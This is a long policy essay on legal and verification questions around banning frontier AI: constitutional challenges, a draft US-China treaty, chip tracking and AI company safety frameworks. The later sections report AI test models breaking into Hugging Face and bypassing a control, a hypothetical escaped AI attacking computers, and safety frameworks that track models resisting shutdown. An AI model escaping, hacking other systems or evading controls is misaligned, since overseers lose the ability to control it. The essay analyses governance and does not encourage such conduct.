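Congress can act only under powers that the Constitution gives it, and the obvious basis for a ban is its power to regulate commerce between the states. Frontier training easily qualifies, because companies buy chips and electricity across state lines and sell the results nationwide. In Gonzales v. Raich (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid people to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use, because such growing could affect the national market. By that reasoning, Congress could also ban a privately funded experiment that produced nothing for sale. The Court ruled in 2012 that Congress may not use this power to force people to buy something, but that limit would not block a ban, which requires no one to buy anything.

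Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it gives that agency power to make rules. The Supreme Court has not struck down a law for failing this requirement since 1935. In June 2025, in FCC v. Consumers' Research, it upheld by six votes to three a scheme that lets a federal agency set the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. A law telling a department to prevent catastrophic loss of control over AI would probably pass. The condition for ending the pause, "clear rules", is vaguer, but Congress could fix this by listing what the rules must contain.

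A president or an existing agency would have more difficulty imposing a ban without Congress. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in Learning Resources v. Trump that a 1977 emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. An order to halt frontier AI under an old statute would face the same objection. The Sanders and Casar bill avoids this objection because Congress would expressly grant the authority.

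Courts would still decide what the statute means. Since Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), they no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If the department declared a model superintelligent, its developer could ask a court to decide what "most domains or tasks" means. Congress could reduce this risk by expressly authorizing the department to choose the tests.

Independence is harder to guarantee. The president can fire the head of a Cabinet department at any time, so a president who disliked the pause could appoint a replacement to issue weak rules and end it within months.

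The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The owner might demand compensation, since the Constitution forbids the government to take private property without paying for it. Courts have made exceptions for dangerous property. In Miller v. Schoene (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease harmful to apple orchards, and the state did not have to pay for the trees' value. A company would have a better claim if the government kept the model for its own use.

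### How clear a crime has to be

The constitutional guarantee of due process forbids criminal laws so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what they prohibit, or that police and prosecutors can apply them as they please. Vagueness is probably the greatest legal weakness of a ban based only on what a model is able to do. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then estimate how dangerous it would be. A jury deciding whether a model could disempower humanity would face a similar task, with much less experience to draw on.

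The government would have some good replies. In Johnson, the court did not condemn laws that apply a general standard to what someone actually did, and a jury could hear evidence about tests of a particular model. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can take legal advice or ask a regulator what the rules mean. They are stricter when the penalty is prison, so Congress could lower the risk by relying on fines. Josh Hawley's 2025 U.S. Senate bill, which would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme, sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

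Prosecutors would probably also have to prove that the developer knew the facts that made the model illegal. In Staples v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man whose rifle could fire automatically, because the jury had been allowed to convict him without finding that he knew it could. Similarly, an engineer who honestly believed that a model was below human level might escape conviction. That could tempt companies not to test their models. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a law that required testing would reduce disputes about what the developer knew.

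A compute threshold removes most of these problems. Every engineer would interpret a limit of 10^25 operations the same way, and a company's own records would usually show whether it had crossed that limit deliberately.

### Whether training a model is speech

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging freedom of speech, and American courts have applied it to computer code. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), another appeals court agreed but let the government regulate what code does when a computer runs it. The court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

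These cases suggest that a law could not easily forbid researchers to publish a paper about a better training method. Running that method on tens of thousands of chips looks much more like an industrial process, but companies could argue that training is a way of gathering and creating information, which the Supreme Court has often treated as speech. A model's weights fall between a paper and a machine, because people share them as files but can't read them as they would source code. No appeals court has settled how the First Amendment applies to training or to weights.

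Judges also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what models write. The mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued the chatbot company Character Technologies, which argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that those words were speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the question. The protection is clearer when a person uses AI to make a statement. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive AI-generated election material because it restricted too much speech.

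Even if the First Amendment applies, the government can win. A law that does not depend on the content of speech has to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. In TikTok v. Garland (January 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would have closed TikTok, which had 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, and accepted that Congress had good reason to fear that China would collect Americans' data. Defenders of an AI ban could cite this ruling because the Court accepted a danger that had not fully materialised. But the owner could have kept TikTok open by selling it, whereas a ban on superintelligence would leave its developer no legal way to continue.

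The wording of the law could decide whether courts uphold it. A compute threshold applies regardless of what a model's output is about, but some of the precursor characteristics depend on the subject, because a model helps to design a biological weapon by producing text on a particular topic. If judges treated those rules as based on content, they would apply a much stricter test, though preventing mass death is about as strong a reason as a government can offer. Requiring approval before release adds another legal risk, because courts are especially hostile to laws that make people get permission before they speak. The department would need fixed criteria, short deadlines and a process for judicial review, and it could not refuse a model because of the political opinions in its output.

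Disclosure rules seem more likely than a ban to survive a court challenge. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI had argued that the law forced the company to speak.

### Freedom of research

Several European constitutions mention research, though the American one does not. Article 5 of Germany's Basic Law declares science, research and teaching free. The article gives parliament a general permission to restrict free expression but not research, so a German law can limit research only to protect something else of constitutional rank, such as human life. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", but it allows limits that have a basis in law, are proportionate and leave the essence of the freedom intact.

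Courts have upheld substantial restrictions on research. In November 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a genetic engineering law that put the locations of modified crops, including research plots, on a public register and made growers liable for contaminating neighbouring fields. The judges agreed that the law interfered with freedom of research, but held that the legislature could act to protect people and the environment before scientists had settled the technology's long-term effects. A German pause on frontier training could be defended with the same reasoning, though it would restrict research more than the register did.

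In Parrillo v. Italy (2015), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a complete ban on donating embryos to research. The woman who brought the case relied on her right to private life rather than on scientific freedom. The judges gave Italy wide discretion because European countries disagreed deeply about the moral status of embryos. European countries also disagree about superintelligence, which suggests the court might let national parliaments decide whether to ban it.

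Proportionality would still limit how a European government drafted a ban. Judges would ask whether a milder rule could give the same protection, so a ban on all language model research would be very hard to defend when the danger comes from a few very large training runs. At the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations, a run on H100 chips would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Few universities could afford that, so the rule would affect almost no academic work. The EU's AI Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A ban on superintelligence could hardly copy that exemption, because every frontier company could call its work research.

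The moral case for free research does not depend on any constitution. People have an interest in understanding the world, and John Stuart Mill argued in On Liberty (1859) that those who silence an opinion assume they cannot be wrong. Governments have also been bad at choosing which science to suppress. The Soviet Union effectively outlawed genetics in 1948 in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, and its biology and farming suffered for years. Nobody can predict which discoveries will matter, so a ban may do far more harm than is apparent at the time. ITIF had this tradition in mind when it objected to "outlawing the advancement of knowledge itself".

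These reasons support the freedom to ask questions and publish answers more strongly than the freedom to use any research method. Doctors may not experiment on patients without consent, however much they might learn. The same kind of objection applies to a training run that could endanger people outside the laboratory, and a government can forbid such a run without forbidding anyone to study intelligence. The companies that run the largest experiments also keep most of their methods secret, which weakens their claim to be adding to public knowledge.

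Safety researchers have a better claim, because some of them need the strongest models to study deception and loss of control. A ban on training could let them keep studying existing models under supervision. If those models were too weak to show how a superintelligence would fail, the ban would prevent some of the research that its supporters want developers to complete before the ban ends.

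## Checking that other countries and hidden projects comply

An American ban on frontier training would not bind a laboratory in China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at around seven months. If only the United States stopped, Chinese developers might soon overtake it, although in Gan's model they would slow down once they had no leader to learn from. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere could catch up within a couple of years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025.

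A government that wanted to ban large language models would have good reason not to rely on a rival's promise to do the same. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that had no inspectors. Whether an international ban is possible therefore depends largely on verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are complying.

### What the draft agreement would require

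Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the draft, which has fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body would handle the daily work. The rules for a training run would depend on its size:

- Below 10^22 operations, developers could train freely.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to submit their code and data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to consent in writing.
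- Above 10^24, training would be illegal, apart from exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology.

The upper limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher's team set it low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to become dangerous, and calls its numbers guesses. Developers could keep running existing models, but could not use more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

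Within 120 days, each country would have to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into sites it had declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

Countries that stayed outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If one tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then take "protective actions", which include sabotaging its computers, seizing its chips and, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A small country might take this threat seriously, but nobody could safely bomb data centres in the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. The main deterrent to cheating by either would be the prospect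 that the other would find out and resume the race.

Scher's team doesn't expect governments to accept all this at once, and outlines a gradual approach. The two countries would first issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on verification. Next they would set up secure communication lines, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate the limits and test them only after that. Each government could see whether the other kept small promises before relying on a large one. But chips would spread and models would improve in the meantime, making the final agreement harder to verify.

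### Finding the chips

Inspectors could track new AI chips fairly easily because few companies are involved in making them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine those factories need. China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. To find chips that companies have already sold, inspectors would have to combine sales records, satellite images, electricity data and interviews with the people who build data centres.

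Suppose a government secretly assembles 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so assume that the developer gets 40% of their full speed. To reach 10^26 operations, the developer needs

10^26 / (10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 289 days.

Inspectors would have several chances to notice the project in that time. An H100 draws 700 watts, so the chips alone would use 7 megawatts around the clock, and cooling would add more. Satellites can detect the waste heat and often see the substation that supplies the power. Someone would also have to buy the chips, and the builders, technicians and researchers would all know something about the site. Under the draft agreement, governments would update their chip registers every 90 days, so the cheating government would have to file about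 three false updates during the run. It could hide the chips in an aluminium smelter, where heavy power use looks normal, so the draft provides for inspecting smelters.

Scher's team thinks intelligence agencies could probably find a site of this size. However, 10^26 operations is a hundred times the draft's limit of 10^24, which the same chips would reach in less than three days. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to find the chips before the run began.

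| Chips in one place | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | How hard to find, according to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 289 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 289 days | 79 years | Quite difficult below this size |

The clusters that inspectors are most likely to miss would therefore take the longest to do anything forbidden. A hidden site with 1,000 chips is the most worrying case in the table because it could break the lower limit in a month and inspectors might not find it.

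At declared sites, inspectors would need to know what the chips were being used for. Training a model requires much more communication between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could install cables that are too slow for training but fast enough to run finished models. They could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun a sample of the operator's declared work. Tamper-resistant chips might eventually report their own activity, but Scher's team estimates that these are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, or the owner would have to switch the chips off.

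Surprise inspections are the weakest part of the draft. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a request from the Executive Council, but the council could make a request only if both the United States and China agreed. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse such an inspection, although no member has ever requested one. American and Chinese intelligence agencies could still investigate on their own, and a veto would arouse suspicion. But a government deciding whether to abandon the agreement would want better evidence than a veto.

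### Smuggled chips and export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 there. The restrictions make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up, so the United States would have more time if it paused alone. They also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are the hardest to trace because the seller's records list the wrong buyer or country.

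Scher's team estimates in the draft agreement that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but gives no source or calculation. Even the lower figure is ten times the number of chips in the example above. If one secret project had all 100,000, it could reach 10^26 operations in 29 days.

Smugglers probably sold the chips to many buyers, and a thousand companies with 100 chips each would be far less dangerous than one project with 100,000. The companies could pool their chips over the internet, but training across distant sites is slower and less efficient, and the draft would ban research into doing it better. The total number of smuggled chips therefore matters less than how many are in one place, which the estimate does not cover. Chinese police could find this out more easily than foreign inspectors, but only if the Chinese government wanted them to.

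Export controls could also give China a reason to join an agreement. Under the draft, members could normally buy chips from one another, so China would gain legal access to hardware it now buys on the black market or makes less well at home. But the United States would have to give up part of its advantage before it knew whether China would comply. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the controls among the questions the two governments need to settle for their talks to succeed.

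### Checking research itself

Because better algorithms would gradually undermine a limit on training, the draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis.

This research is much harder to detect than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. A university group might own that many, and Scher knows of no method that could find every such cluster. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a hidden team would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at a larger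 scale.

The number of people to watch is also fairly small. Scher thinks that perhaps tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI, and that most would stop if the work became a crime. He informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. A few committed researchers could still make progress, and a government running a secret project could protect its staff from prosecution.

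The paper lists 28 methods for checking or supporting compliance. Some would look for secret projects, and others would monitor companies that had declared themselves. The main ones differ a good deal in what they can detect and whom they affect:

| Method | What it could detect | Cost to privacy or science |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | Secret projects, if an insider objects | Low |
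| Intelligence gathering and interviews | Hidden teams, suspicious hiring and chip rentals | Governments watch researchers and people close to them |
| International search warrants | Notes and experiment records at a suspected site | Officials search private property and computers |
| Automated review of code | New training methods at declared companies | Trade secrets could leak |
| Monitoring software on work devices | Banned work by employees of those companies | Employees are under constant observation |
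| Review of research plans and papers | Banned work that someone does openly or by accident | Delays, and possible censorship of permitted work |
| Review of training code on declared chips | New methods that a secret project wants to use on a large scale | Developers must reveal their code |
| Automated screening of AI conversations | AI systems that carry out banned research | Software reads what users write |

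Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2 billion to people who reported financial wrongdoing, usually 10–30% of the penalties it collected. An AI scheme could offer similar rewards, but informants in authoritarian countries would risk prison or worse, so Scher would offer asylum to them and their families.

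For declared companies, Scher prefers automated checks that alert a human only when they find something suspicious. These could protect trade secrets better than a foreign inspector reading every file, but each government would have to trust that the software worked and that the company was giving the software all its code. An AI reviewer might also miss violations, by mistake or because someone had tricked it.

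Reviewing the code for training runs on declared chips would also make it harder to exploit algorithms developed in secret. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a few dozen chips, but could not use it on a large declared cluster without revealing it to inspectors. To keep it hidden, the team would need a large secret cluster, which would be easier to find.

AI that can do research makes verification harder. A secret project now needs both chips and experts, who might reveal it. Once AI systems can do the experts' work, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, so fewer people could inform on it. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem.

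Such a project might not need to steal a model. Scher estimates that the methods available to the open-source community are perhaps several months behind the frontier. Finke's seven-month figure compares countries rather than open and closed models, but it is a rough guide to how far open models lag, because the strongest models with published weights are Chinese. If the gap is about that size, any ban would begin with nearly up-to-date models already on private computers around the world. A ban would therefore be much harder to enforce if it began after open models could do AI research than if it began before.

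Scher warns that governments could misuse these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A list of people with dangerous knowledge, and access to their work devices, would help any government that wanted to silence its critics. The draft would also forbid people to teach or publish prohibited research, and American courts would probably treat that as a restriction on speech. The United States already classifies nuclear weapons designs by default, even those that private citizens work out on their own. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled the question.

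How much the agreement would hinder science depends heavily on which research it bans, and Scher's paper deliberately leaves that open. Inspectors could enforce a narrow ban on new training methods for the largest models mainly by checking a few companies. A broad ban would also affect many university researchers, because a method that makes a small medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a frontier model.

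### How an agreement should end

Finke examined the major treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specifies the conditions under which its restrictions would end completely. Most instead specify how long the treaty lasts or how a country can leave. An AI agreement would need such conditions more, because governments would be giving up large benefits that they hoped to enjoy later.

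Finke sees the closest precedent as the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their ability to launch nuclear weapons. It had detailed technical limits and inspections, much as an AI agreement would. It was to last 15 years, with a possible five-year extension, and either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" put its supreme interests at risk.

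Finke proposes a shorter term for an AI agreement because the technology changes faster. The agreement would cap training compute for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken that long, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

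Scher's draft is much stricter. It has no end date, and a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Few governments would give up that much freedom unless they were already very frightened of superintelligence. But Finke's version gives a lot of power to any major country that wants to resume development, because that country could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse an extension.

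Writing a condition that shows AI has become safe is also hard. Finke describes a system that faced 3,000 hours of paid attempts to make it produce harmful answers, and no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the agreement had used the first test as its condition, members would have lifted the cap based on a result that the public overturned in less than a week. A panel of experts could consider more evidence than any single test, but its members might disagree, and companies would stand to gain or lose a lot of money from their decision.

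START's later history is not encouraging. The United States and Russia extended its successor, New START, for five years in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended, and the treaty has now expired. Nuclear limits were also easier to keep up to date than AI limits would be, because better algorithms can make AI systems more powerful without any new hardware.

### Where the United States and China stand

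Neither government has proposed anything like the draft agreement. Trump preferred an accord with American companies to joint control of frontier models and has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The same article reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, says AI must develop under human control.

The two governments are talking, however. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch. Later that year, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the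 two countries had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president, and Trump and Xi did not agree to new ones until May 2026.

Xi visited Washington that September. The two sides announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In the official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese government called it AI. Negotiators of a ban on superintelligence would first have to agree on a definition of the term.

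The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning might persuade China that the attack was an accident. But as of mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also depends on each side reporting its own accidents, so it would not reveal a project that a government wanted to hide.

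China's public position is more favourable to cooperation than Trump's, but it does not call for a halt. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry wants the two countries to promote AI development as well as improve its governance. Xiao (2026), at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition. Another Chinese expert, quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow projects such as exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises.

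Each country also has reasons to distrust a halt. Under the draft's cap, the United States would lose its lead in AI, as Scher's team acknowledges. China might gain from that, but it would have to let American inspectors into its data centres and stop trying to design better chips while American companies still had the best ones.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Shared testing methods would be useful even without a ban, and inspectors could use them if the two countries later agreed to one. The next round of talks was due by the end of November. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as forthcoming.

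## Self-regulation by AI companies

With no international agreement in force, frontier companies decide most of their own precautions. The European Union and a few American states have passed binding rules for them, but American companies don't need government approval to train a stronger model. Their voluntary promises largely determine how carefully they test it and what they do about a bad result.

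### The case for self-regulation

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. They watch the models' behaviour change during training, and they can read the models' reasoning even when they hide it from customers. A regulator would have to get most of this information from developers.

Companies can also change their rules quickly. In mid-September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. A month later the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). By early December, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI.

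Good practices may also spread by example, through what Amodei calls the Race to the Top. Recruits tell rivals why they chose Anthropic, and he expects other companies to copy the safety techniques it publishes. He also thinks detailed public reports on risk help outsiders oversee the industry. He believes all this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for the others.

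The spread of safety frameworks gives him some support. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By February 2025, METR's list also included policies from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. But governments had asked for these policies in the meantime, so Anthropic's example was only one cause. Publishing a policy also costs a company much less than delaying a product.

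### From a test to a safeguard

Most frameworks follow roughly the same steps:

1. The company names a danger, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons.
2. It sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the danger would become serious.
3. It tests new models, often using a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because refusals could hide what the model is able to do.
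4. If a model reaches the threshold, or the tests can't rule this out, the company adds safeguards.
5. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company holds the model back.

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help someone with basic technical training to make a biological or chemical weapon. It released the model with filters that block dangerous answers about such weapons, and better protected the model's weights against theft.

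Anthropic has another threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. Testers can't tell whether a model has reached it by using a set of questions, because the danger comes from what many copies of the model do inside the company over months. Anthropic instead publishes risk reports that draw on several kinds of evidence. In its February 2026 report, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

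Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But it said that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that the report understated how much AI was accelerating research.

METR, which had by then seen a great deal of internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

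Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that outside review influenced the company. If METR is right about July, the company took almost four months to acknowledge that it had reached its own warning level.

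### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The White House first obtained voluntary commitments on frontier AI in July 2023. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises, and nine more companies joined over the following year. Among other things, the companies promised to let outsiders test their models before release, protect unreleased weights from theft, and publish what their models could and could not do.

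That October President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists it as defunct. The companies' own promises remained in place because the companies had agreed to keep them until equivalent regulations took effect. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, still counted them among the building blocks of American AI safety.

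Sixteen companies went further at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define a level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. A company that kept this last promise strictly would in effect have imposed a conditional pause on itself.

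Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris deadline and finished it in August. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual report on its safety tests, which it published weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul agreement set no penalties and gave nobody the authority to decide who was right.

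### The White House accord of September 2026

In August 2026, soon after OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, the White House and the leading companies agreed on another voluntary framework. The government kept the rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 promises, did not sign.

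Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
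- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Some companies had less to change than the announcement implied. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that several of the practices were already in place, including controls like the one OpenAI's model bypassed in July.

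The signatories set no deadlines until they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 (a goal) | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

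Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The accord also does not define which auditors count as independent. Avani Desai (2026), who runs the auditing firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or ask for an audit too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but accountants adopted similar conflict-of-interest rules long ago.

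The accord gives outsiders a larger and more permanent role than the 2023 promises did. But unlike the Seoul commitments, its four layers include no level of risk at which a company must stop.

### How companies score

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues tested whether 16 AI companies had kept their 2023 promises to the White House. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

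Because the researchers used only public evidence, their scores reflected companies' openness as much as their conduct. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and it might have good reasons to keep the details from potential thieves. But the public can't distinguish that company from one with no security, so a promise that nobody can check gives people little reason for confidence.

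A company can also keep all its promises and still be unsafe if it promised too little. Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from each of the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. This is some evidence against the Race to the Top, because the better practices were already public and rivals had not copied them.

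In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an expert panel's grades for eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI did best with a C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to control superintelligence. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its criteria may be stricter than a neutral body's. All three assessments came before the incidents of 2026.

### Companies that rewrote their rules

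A company that writes its own safety rules can relax them as well as strengthen them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first check that any such change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and would announce the change. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework. Google DeepMind strengthened its own framework that September by adding a threshold for models that manipulate people and paying more attention to models that might resist shutdown.

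Anthropic made the biggest change. In its 2023 policy it had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a commitment to regular risk reports, some of them reviewed by outsiders. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept racing ahead. The promise to pause therefore no longer applied when Anthropic reached its threshold for automated research that November.

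Kaplan may be right that one company could achieve little by stopping alone. But OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their rules because of what rivals were doing or might do. Voluntary promises of this kind are least reliable when the models are most dangerous, because competition will probably be fiercest then.

### Ignored warnings and escaped models

Months before the July break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures (The New York Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). Some staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 (Reuters, *OpenAI Employees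 Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, 2026).

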